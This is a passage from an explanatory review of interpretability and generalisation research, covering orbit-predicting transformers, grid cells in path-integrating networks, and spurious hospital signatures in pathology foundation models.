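Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems to predict only the size of the force. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five different samples of the network's predictions. The search could combine the true masses and distance using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals.

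| Sample | Formula recovered for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas omit the distance. The same search returned Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions, so the data and the search were adequate to recover the law from any model that generalised from the true state.

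Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no short law, that formula fits the noise in the sample. The results are strong evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law, but only weak evidence that it applied five other laws.

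The test could also seem unfair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. The path therefore contains little information about the mass, although the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by supplying the true force at two points of every test orbit. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The formula from that network was m₁/exp(r), which correctly decreases with distance but is still wrong.

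### What the training target rewards

Results from the board game Othello suggest one reason for such failures. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games to predict the next move from the moves so far. Here the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. They gave each board a random yes-or-no label, fine-tuned copies of the networks on small sets of labelled examples, and computed two scores on which 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The first score is high if the copies give the same answer for different move sequences that lead to the same board, and the second is high if they give different answers for different boards.

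The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that had never learned Othello, fine-tuned on the same examples, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves made the network worse at telling boards apart. It confused two boards more often when they allowed the same next moves (a score of 0.46) than when they did not (0.63). This makes sense because training rewarded the network for predicting moves, and boards with the same legal moves require nearly the same prediction. But shared moves explain only part of the confusion, since 0.63 is well below the 0.84 scored by the transformer that had never learned Othello.

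A network can also score low on this probe and still contain information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to predict whether black or white had more pieces, the transformer previously trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, and the one without that training reached 75.4%. The probe measures what information a network uses when it has few examples, which may be much less than it could use with more training.

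### Tokens, noise and the length of the past

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on planets to design choices, starting with the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins is about two million kilometres wide, or 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the sun. The network stores a separate list of 768 numbers for every bin, and these numbers start out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but before training their lists are no more alike than those of any other two bins. The network has to learn during training that the bins lie in order along a line.

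Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa and colleagues had published and trained a linear probe to read a bin's position from its list of numbers. The R² was about 0.86 for both coordinates. When they plotted a circular orbit from the probe's readings, the points formed four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. A network must be able to work out distance to compute a force that depends on it, and Liu and colleagues consider this map too inaccurate for that.

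The probe result alone doesn't establish that, because the probe examines only the lists attached to the bins, before any layer has processed them, and detects only information in linear form. A network that predicts the next position with an R² above 0.9999 must hold positions accurately in some form, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be nonlinear. Their better evidence comes from changing the design and observing the effect.

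They first used a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line, and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The share of the variation in position that the probe missed followed

1 − R² ∝ V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the missed share by about 2.5, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. Storing more than about eight numbers per bin brought little improvement. Vafa and colleagues chose fine bins for precision, but this made it harder for the network to learn where the bins were.

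Vafa and colleagues also tried feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers, but tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because tokens limit the build-up of errors. To predict a long stretch of orbit, the network uses each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Tokens reduce this problem by restricting the output to a fixed set of values. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the past positions during training also solves it, because the network learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With noise, plain coordinates were more accurate than tokens at every amount of data tested. Vafa and colleagues' accuracy comparison was fair, but it favoured tokens only because they trained without noise, and in that case tokens could be more accurate when data were plentiful, as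 theirs were.

Even with plain coordinates and noise, a network that received a long history did not favour force. The last design choice was the context length, the number of past positions that the network receives. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration, and over a short time step Δt this gives approximately

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) − (Δt)² GM r(now) / |r(now)|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path towards the sun. Two past positions are therefore enough, provided the network computes something equivalent to the bend. A network with 100 past positions can avoid this by fitting an ellipse to them and continuing along the curve.

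Liu and colleagues trained networks with both context lengths and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. One set was the size of the force and its two components. The other described the ellipse by its length, its width and a vector pointing to the planet's closest approach to the sun.

| Past positions supplied | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Error over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
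| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

At intermediate lengths the networks shifted gradually from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian.

The two networks differ less than their labels suggest. Both sets of quantities can be read from both networks with an R² of about 0.9 or more. This is unsurprising because the two theories are closely related: if the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse. Someone who probed only the long-context network, and only for force, would get an R² of about 0.9 and might report that the network had learned the law of gravity.

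A probe can also find the force in a simpler way, because rearranging the equation above shows that the components of the force are approximately a weighted sum of three successive positions. If one layer holds the two input positions and an accurate prediction of the third, a linear probe can compute this sum, however the network made the prediction. The size of the force is not such a sum, so the high score for size is more informative than the score for the components.

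Two differences from the original study also matter. Liu and colleagues simulated suns of equal mass, so force depends on position alone, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. Liu and colleagues also measured what a probe could read from the network, while Vafa and colleagues measured what the network did when it learned a new task. A network may have an excellent linear representation of force without relying on it to generalise, so researchers would need to apply the inductive bias probe to the short-context network before they could say that it overturns the earlier result.

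### Choosing a design without knowing the law

Liu and colleagues knew which answer was right, but a scientist in Kepler's position, without knowing the answer, would normally choose the network that predicts best. In this experiment, that is the long-context network, because a curve fitted to 100 noisy points is more reliable than an acceleration estimated from two. Choosing by predictive accuracy would therefore have led the scientist to ellipses rather than to the law that explains them.

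Liu and colleagues chose a context of exactly two because Newton's law links acceleration to position. They present the choice as a general assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past. That is reasonable in fundamental physics but less safe in much of biology and medicine, where researchers seldom measure everything that matters and older observations can carry information about what they missed. For example, a patient's blood pressure last year may help to predict next week's even if this morning's reading is available.

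The choice of coordinates also builds in assumptions. Liu and colleagues placed the sun at the origin, so their network did not have to make Copernicus's move from an Earth-centred to a sun-centred system. Another model reconstructs the planets' orbits accurately from the angles at which they appear in the sky, representing the path of Mars around the sun as an ellipse with a few adjustable parameters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) attributes this success to inductive biases that arguably put some of Kepler's insight into the model beforehand, but considers it plausible that a more powerful network could do without them. The long-context transformer partly supports that possibility, because it was not given the formula for an ellipse, although it did receive positions relative to the sun.

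The methods of analysis have a similar limitation. A linear probe needs a property that somebody has already named, symbolic regression needs a list of candidate variables, and the inductive bias probe needs a theory to test. Both teams acknowledge this. The methods can check whether a network contains a theory that people have already proposed, but nobody could have used them to find Newton's theory in 1610, decades before he proposed it.

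A scientist who didn't know the law could still train networks at many context lengths and report which quantities are easy to read from each one. This would produce a list of candidate theories and the assumption behind each. To choose between them, the scientist would need a situation where their predictions differ. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same predictions for one planet orbiting one star, but a third heavy body pulls the planet off its ellipse, and only Newton's law covers that case. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks will do better in unfamiliar situations of this kind.

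### Grid cells

In neuroscience, researchers have used networks to explain a pattern they had already observed in the brain. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation, fire whenever an animal stands at certain points on the floor. These points form a triangular lattice, with six neighbours around each point. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. The nearby hippocampus contains place cells, which fire at one or a few seemingly random locations.

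Neuroscientists suspected early on that grid cells serve path integration, the process of tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. This would explain how an animal can find its way in the dark, but not why the cells fire in a lattice. From 2018, several groups tried to answer that question by training recurrent networks, which carry activations from one moment to the next. Each network received the speed and direction of a simulated animal and had to report its position. The researchers then mapped where in the room each unit was active, and some of the maps looked like grids.

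They took this as an explanation of the brain. If a network that has to track position develops grids of its own accord, then perhaps the brain has grids because it has to track position. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, added a mathematical account of when the lattices should form. The highlights of a later version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, put the finding in one line: "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". (An RNN is a recurrent network, and nonnegative firing means that a unit's activation cannot fall below zero.)

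The explanation works only if the task produced the grids. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks. The networks differed in the type of recurrent network, training method, seed and many other settings, in particular the readout target, which is the form in which the network has to report its position. A network passed if its position error was below 10 centimetres in a room 2.2 metres square. It counted as having grid-like units if even one unit had a high grid score, which measures how closely a unit's map resembles a hexagonal lattice.

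Nearly 90% of the networks learned to track position, and only about 10% of those had any grid-like units, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). This is underspecification, since thousands of networks tracked position well without grid-like units. The 10% depends on which settings the researchers sampled, so it is not the probability that path integration produces grids. They concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, which probably raised the figure.

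The breakdown by readout target is more informative. The simplest targets are the coordinates of the position, or its distance and angle from a fixed point. Another kind imitates place cells. Each output unit has a preferred location and should be most active when the animal is there. In the plain version, the target activity falls off with distance from that location along a bell curve, or Gaussian. The version that matters for grids subtracts a second, wider bell curve:

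target(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²)

Here d is the distance between the animal and the unit's preferred location, α_E and α_I are the heights of the two curves, and σ_E and σ_I are their widths. The formula gives a peak surrounded by a ring of negative values. The published code used a variant, the difference of softmaxes, which rescales the two curves before subtracting one from the other. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the papers described the formula above with equal heights and did not mention the variant.

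| What the network had to output | Grid-like lattices? |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, or distance and angle | No |
| Gaussian peaks | No |
| Difference of Gaussians with equal heights | No |
| Difference of Gaussians with heights tuned close to the softmax variant | One run in 1,086 did as well as the softmax variant |
| Difference of softmaxes, all of one suitable width | Yes |
| Difference of softmaxes, with varied widths and several peaks per unit | No |

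The only successful run among the 1,086 used seed 1, and two runs with the same settings but seeds 0 and 2 failed. The last row is the most damaging for a claim about the brain, because real place cells vary in width and often have several peaks. Networks with these more realistic targets tracked position as accurately as the others, but their grids disappeared.

### Where the lattice comes from

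The theory of Sorscher and colleagues explains why the target matters so much. With Gaussian peaks, the targets for two positions become steadily less alike as the positions move apart. The negative ring instead gives the set of targets a preferred wavelength. A network with a limited number of units can reproduce such targets most efficiently with waves of that length, and three sets of these waves crossing at 60° form a hexagonal lattice. Requiring activations to stay above zero is supposed to favour hexagons over squares.

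This argument involves neither velocity nor movement. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, point out that Sorscher and colleagues themselves obtained grid-like units in simple networks that received no velocity signal and only had to reproduce the targets. So networks can develop grids from the special target alone, but rarely do when trained on the task without it.

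The target also determines the spacing of the lattice. When Schaeffer and colleagues widened the peaks in the target, the grids widened too. Almost every network had a single spacing, whereas an animal has several modules with different spacings. Because researchers set the spacing through their choice of target, the spacing in such a network is not a prediction about the brain.

In reply, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, argued that the new results confirmed their theory, because grids appeared robustly where it predicted them and failed to appear where it did not. This is a fair defence of the theory, since predicting which networks will form lattices is worth more than finding some that do by chance. It gives less support to the claim that path integration explains grids, because the theory's predictions depend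 on the training target.

The two sides also disagreed about how sensitive the grids are to the width of the target. Sorscher and colleagues found that grids survived when the width varied between 11 and 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues had varied it from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids disappeared after modest changes. They got the same result when they repeated their test with networks as large as those in the reply. The findings are compatible if grids are stable within a narrow range of widths and rare outside it.

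Sorscher and colleagues also released code in which plain Gaussian targets did produce lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues examined it and found that the lattices were square and that the network had a different design, including a layer with dropout, which randomly switched off half the units at each training step. With little or no dropout, or with a different learning rate or training algorithm, the lattices disappeared, but the network still tracked position well. They also found that the theory did not fully describe the trained networks. Keeping activations above zero raised the scores for hexagonal lattices, as predicted, but raised the scores for square ones even more.

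There was one more argument in favour of the grid networks. An earlier study had used their activations to predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice, and the predictions were nearly as good as those based on recordings from other mice. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this reflects the richness of the activations more than any detailed resemblance to the brain. They measured richness with the participation ratio,

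(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If three components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3, and if one component has all the variance, it is 1. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse recordings better. A linear fit with more independent ingredients can match almost anything more closely, so this would explain the good predictions without any similarity in mechanism. The evidence is only a correlation across a small set of networks, although other groups found the same pattern for vision in monkeys and hearing in humans.

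Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who was not involved in the work, told the McGovern Institute that reproducing a known result is less impressive than predicting a new one, because networks have so many adjustable parameters. Experimenters described grid cells in 2005, so everyone who trained these networks knew what a successful result would look like.

### Does path integration explain grid cells after all?

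In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review two decades of this research. They judge the need for finely tuned settings "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use those settings. They consider the readout target a far more serious problem, because the lattice depends on the target's negative ring and real place cells fit a plain Gaussian better. This dependence could still turn out to be a prediction about how place cells and grid cells interact, but Dorrell and Whittington know of no evidence for it.

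The theory also requires that place cells, as a population, cover the room uniformly, so that the similarity between two positions depends only on the distance and direction between them. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) tested this assumption with place-cell recordings from 320 sessions and concluded that it is unlikely to hold in real brains.

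Yet Dorrell and Whittington conclude that path integration is a necessary part of the explanation. Their argument rests on the shared orientation of the lattices within a module, which had received little attention in the dispute. Models that only have to encode positions efficiently can produce hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups rotated 30° from each other, a pattern experimenters do not find in animals. When the model also has to update its position from movement, the lattices line up, because alignment makes updating simple. If one cell in an aligned module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal is in the room.

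Dorrell and Whittington computed the best code for position under different requirements to separate their effects. They compared a linear objective, which keeps rewarding the model for separating positions that are already easy to distinguish, with a nonlinear one, which stops once two positions are clearly distinct.

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
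| Linear | Place cells with one field each | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

These results hold when neurons are scarce. With plenty of neurons, place cells are best in every case. The table makes the role of the task much clearer than the early networks did, because in both rows grids appear only when path integration is required. But the task alone is not enough, since the number of modules depends on the objective and the whole effect depends on the number of neurons. Dorrell and Whittington proposed the nonlinear objective, and Schaeffer and colleagues have since used it in networks that develop several aligned modules. Schaeffer was one of the sharpest critics of the earlier networks, but these newer networks also produce grids from path integration, with a longer and more explicit list of added constraints.

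Even networks with realistic grid-like units may not use them as the brain does. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which standard recurrent networks could track position without their grid-like units. Other units, active along parallel stripes across the room, seemed to track position instead. A later analysis suggests that such a network splits the problem into two one-dimensional problems and solves them with the striped units. It then builds grids from the stripes because the training objective rewards grids. In the leading model of the brain's circuit, the grid cells themselves track position. A researcher who compared only the maps of single units would have missed this difference.

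Much of the evidence for path integration in the brain comes from animals. Removing one type of receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex in mice disrupted grid cells but left other cells that respond to location working, and the mice became worse at tasks that depend on path integration. Recordings also suggest that grid cells and related cells are connected in the shifted pattern that the leading circuit model requires.

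In the published peer review of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a reviewer separates two uses of network models of grid cells that researchers often mix. If nobody knows what grid cells are for, a researcher can impose realistic biological constraints, train a network on a candidate task, and count the appearance of grids as evidence that grid cells serve that task. If experiments have already established the task, the researcher can vary the constraints to learn which ones produce grids. Critics faulted the early network studies for attempting both at once. Because researchers could choose both the task and the readout target, the appearance of grids could not count as evidence for either.

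## When is a feature that predicts well still spurious?

A feature that predicts the target well in the available data is spurious, or a shortcut, if it stops doing so when conditions change. Many shortcuts come from a confounder, a variable that is associated with both the input and the target and so creates a misleading association between them. Researchers often have little control over how their data came about. Medical images, for example, come from hospitals that differ in their equipment, procedures and patients, and a network can learn those differences instead of the disease. In a collection of X-rays, the confounder might be the hospital that took each picture, and the shortcut might be a feature that responds to a mark this hospital leaves in the corner.

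### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each send 1,000 scans. 80% of the patients at the first hospital have the disease, compared with 20% at the second. A network uses only the hospital mark on each scan, labelling every scan from the first hospital "diseased" and every scan from the second "healthy".

| Test set | Diseased | Healthy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, usual patients | 800 | 200 | 80% |
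| Second hospital, usual patients | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| Balanced set from either hospital | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Both hospitals, with their disease rates swapped | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

Setting aside a random tenth of the scans for testing would not reveal the problem, because those scans have the same mix of hospitals and patients as the rest.

The network has also fitted the data correctly. Suppose the scans also show a genuine sign of the disease, a shadow found in 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy ones. At the second hospital, 150 diseased patients and 200 healthy ones have the shadow, so "healthy" is the better guess even for patients who have it. At the first, 200 diseased patients and 150 healthy ones lack the shadow, so "diseased" is the better guess even for patients without it. The most accurate rule for these data therefore uses only the mark.

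Looking inside the network might not reveal that a feature is spurious. A feature that responds to the first hospital's mark has a precision and recall of 0.8 for the disease, so its F1 score is also 0.8, well above the 0.5 that Simon and Zou required for proteins. The score would be just as high on a second half of the data, and removing the feature would change the network's answers. A researcher could therefore show that the network depends on this feature and still be wrong to call it a sign of disease.

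*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

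Researchers had long known of such failures under names such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unintended cues. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues brought the cases together and sorted decision rules by the tests they pass.

| Kind of rule | Training data | New data from the same source | Data from changed conditions |
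|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended | Works | Works | Works |

In one example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Someone could sort these pictures by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Nothing in the training pictures identified shape as the intended feature. The network's design mattered too, because a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

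A shortcut need not come from a confounder. Image networks often classify animals by skin texture and largely ignore shape, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Skin texture is a real property of elephants, but it becomes a shortcut because the network treats it as sufficient to identify one.

### Why networks favour easy features

In the hospital example, relying on the mark was the best policy for the data. Networks can also rely on a shortcut more than the data justify. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies this by distinguishing a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

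They built artificial datasets in which they could set the two separately. Each example belongs to one of two classes and has two hidden quantities, a core feature z_c and a potential shortcut z_s. The sign of each quantity points to the correct class with a chosen probability. For the core feature this was always 90%, and for the shortcut it was 90% or less. The network never receives the two quantities directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

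x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions and α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it any more informative.

After training, the researchers tested each network on a grid of 900 inputs that covered all combinations of the two quantities evenly. For each feature, they measured how closely the network's answers followed its sign, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. The network's reliance on the shortcut is the first figure minus the second:

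reliance = agreement with z_s − agreement with z_c

A network's reliance score is 1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtracted that classifier's score from the network's and called the difference the shortcut bias.

When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was right less often than the core feature. For example, they showed a bias toward the shortcut when it was right 85% of the time and appeared 64 times as strongly. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

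The mathematical explanation uses the fact that a very wide network with one hidden layer behaves approximately like a sum of fixed functions. If the hidden layer is linear, the sum has a single term. Making one feature stronger then multiplies the whole prediction by a constant and leaves its shape unchanged, so by the researchers' measure the network favours neither feature. A common kind of nonlinear unit, the ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer of ReLUs adds a second term to the sum, and strengthening a feature now changes the balance between the two terms. The network becomes more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

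α × μ

where μ measures predictivity, as the distance of each class's average from zero. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The less predictive feature should therefore win once it appears about 1.24 times as strongly as the other.

This calculation is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. It assumes small variation within each class and replaces the exact ReLU formula with a quadratic approximation. Even then, the two features differ only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The evidence that the bias can be large comes from the experiments, which used much bigger differences in strength.

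Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in images. When a coloured circle and a coloured square both indicated the class, a standard image network favoured the circle if it covered more pixels, even when it was less reliable. In pictures of birds, the network relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Removing parts of the background or its colour made the network better at recognising birds against backgrounds that pointed to the wrong class.

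In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, easy properties took up a larger share of the activations, but the networks still computed the hard ones because the task required both. Here, the network can do reasonably well with the easy feature alone, so the imbalance also affects its answers.

### Hospital signatures in pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Several groups have trained foundation models, large networks that others can adapt to many tasks, on millions of images of such slides. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which affects the whole image, whereas the cells that matter for a diagnosis may fill only part of it. If Hermann and colleagues are right, the features that identify a laboratory should be highly available.

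De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly it shapes the learned representations. They took 2,000 small patches of tissue from five types of cancer and five medical centres and ran them through ten foundation models. For every patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar activations. Their Robustness Index is

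R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts added up over all patches. A value above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the centre on which patches lie close together, and there is no upper limit. Only one model, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. The lowest, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74. A simple linear classifier could identify the centre from the activations with an accuracy of 93.2% to 99.3%, depending on the model, but could identify the cancer type with an accuracy of only 69% to 83%.

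The last comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since some patches may not contain enough information to identify the cancer, while the stain is visible in nearly all of them. De Jong and colleagues have better evidence that the signature does harm. They used a classifier that assigns each patch to the most common class among its neighbours, and examined its mistakes on breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours that caused a mistake would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

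### A new index with a different scale

De Jong and members of another group then developed a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, presented in June 2026. It contains around 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. It also has a "robustness index", but the formula has changed:

R = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours of the same biological class from other centres, and OS is the number of neighbours of other classes from the same centre. The new index runs from 0 to 1 and leaves out neighbours that share both class and centre, because they could be close for either reason.

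Suppose a patch has 50 neighbours, of which 35 share its class and its centre, 5 share only its class and 10 share only its centre. The original index is 40/45, or 0.89, and the new one is 5/15, or 0.33. If equal numbers of neighbours shared only the class and only the centre, the original index would be 1 and the new one 0.5. A score of 0.88 therefore means that the centre dominates on the original index but biology clearly dominates on the new one.

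*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports PathoROB scores of 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 foundation models. None was fully robust, and models trained on more data tended to score higher. According to BIFOLD, the hospital of origin could be predicted from the models' activations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier built on such a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence, because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

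The PathoROB index can depend on a small part of the data. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined it on Camelyon, a set of 20,400 patches of lymph node tissue, with 11 neighbours per patch. Most patches contributed nothing to the score because all their neighbours shared both their class and their centre. Between 10% and 46% of patches contributed, depending on the model, and two models' scores could come from quite different patches.

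Grisi and colleagues instead compared each patch's average distance to its five nearest neighbours of type SO with its average distance to its five nearest of type OS. They call a patch confounder-dominated if the OS neighbours are, on average, at least as close as the SO neighbours. Their results for four of the models show that we can learn little about the rest of the representation from the accuracy of a diagnosis.

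| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, medical centre | PathoROB index | Confounder-dominated patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 99% | 96% | 0.81 | 13% |
| CONCH | 97% | 95% | 0.66 | 23% |
| Hibou-L | 97% | 100% | 0.01 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 92% | 91% | 0.56 | 35% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well, but Hibou-L places nearly every patch closer to a different kind of tissue from the same centre than to the same kind from another centre. DINOv2-B, in the last row, is a useful baseline because it was trained on ordinary photographs rather than pathology slides. It had a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models, and the centre was slightly harder to predict from its activations than from those of any pathology model. The activations of a general image network therefore also contain the centre's signature, but training on pathology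 slides usually made the signature more prominent. This makes sense because such training rewards a network for representing whatever recurs in the slides, and staining recurs as reliably as anatomy.

### Does a readable signature do harm?

A network can encode which hospital an image came from without a later classifier using that information. The two are connected, since Grisi and colleagues found that models with better margins lost less accuracy when a linear probe trained on their activations could use the medical centre as a shortcut. The strength of the connection depends on the classifier. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared two classifiers on skin tumours from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. One learned which patches to attend to, and the other only measured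 similarity to the average of each class. The first was more accurate, and its accuracy depended less on how strongly the activations clustered by hospital.

Other results are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the stain and the scanner for soft tissue tumours and found that several foundation models held up well, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. One of them, Virchow, scored below 1 on the original Robustness Index.

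The slide a patch comes from can be a confounder, as well as the hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte used nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from a single institution. From the activations of seven models, they could tell which slide a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, against 11% by chance. Classifiers that graded the cancer were 20 to 27 percentage points more accurate on new patches from a slide they had trained on than on patches from a new slide. This is one reason researchers put all of a patient's patches in either the training data or the test data, not both.

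HistoEncoder, the model with the most recognisable slides, was also the most accurate on new slides. Patients' tissue differs for both biological and technical reasons, so a model that represents fine biological detail may make individual slides easier to recognise. A high score for identifying the slide or the centre is a reason to look for shortcuts, but researchers still have to show that a prediction depends on them.

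### Repairing the models

If the signature is a nuisance, researchers can try to remove it through training. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten existing models a little further, without diagnostic labels, to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved. The table compares four models that de Jong and colleagues had also tested.

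| Model | Original index | PathoROB index before | PathoROB index after | Camelyon only, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 and 0.94 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.54 and 0.90 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.01 and 0.24 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.02 and 0.70 |

The change in Phikon-v2 was especially clear. Before fine-tuning, when an algorithm grouped the Camelyon patches by their activations, the groups partly matched the medical centres and did not match the presence of cancer at all. Afterwards the reverse was true. None of the five centres had contributed to the fine-tuning, so the model had not just memorised their signatures. The centre still dominated on Camelyon for Phikon, despite its respectable average of 0.63.

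Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting a model's final activations can reduce the scanner signature but not remove it. When they plotted the activations for the same tissue from different scanners, the clouds of points had similar shapes and were mostly shifted relative to one another, which alone would suggest that subtracting the shift is enough. But they also ran a harder test, which asked whether a model could match a patch to the same patch from another scanner when very similar patches of neighbouring tissue were also available. Before fine-tuning, the one model they traced layer by layer could do this only in its last few layers. After fine-tuning, the ability appeared about eight layers earlier.

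Removing the signature could have removed useful biology, but average performance on other tasks improved slightly. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on a set of 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The 43% improvement that the researchers advertise refers to the models' ranks, not their accuracy. They also acknowledge that the PathoROB index does not directly measure how accurate predictions, such as those of survival, would be in a new hospital.

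### Beer and knee X-rays

All these tests require researchers to know the confounder and have a label for it. A negative control can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. The researcher trains the same kind of network on the same images to predict something the images should contain no information about. If the network succeeds, the images are related to the answer in some way the researcher did not expect, and the network may rely on the same relationship when it predicts a disease.

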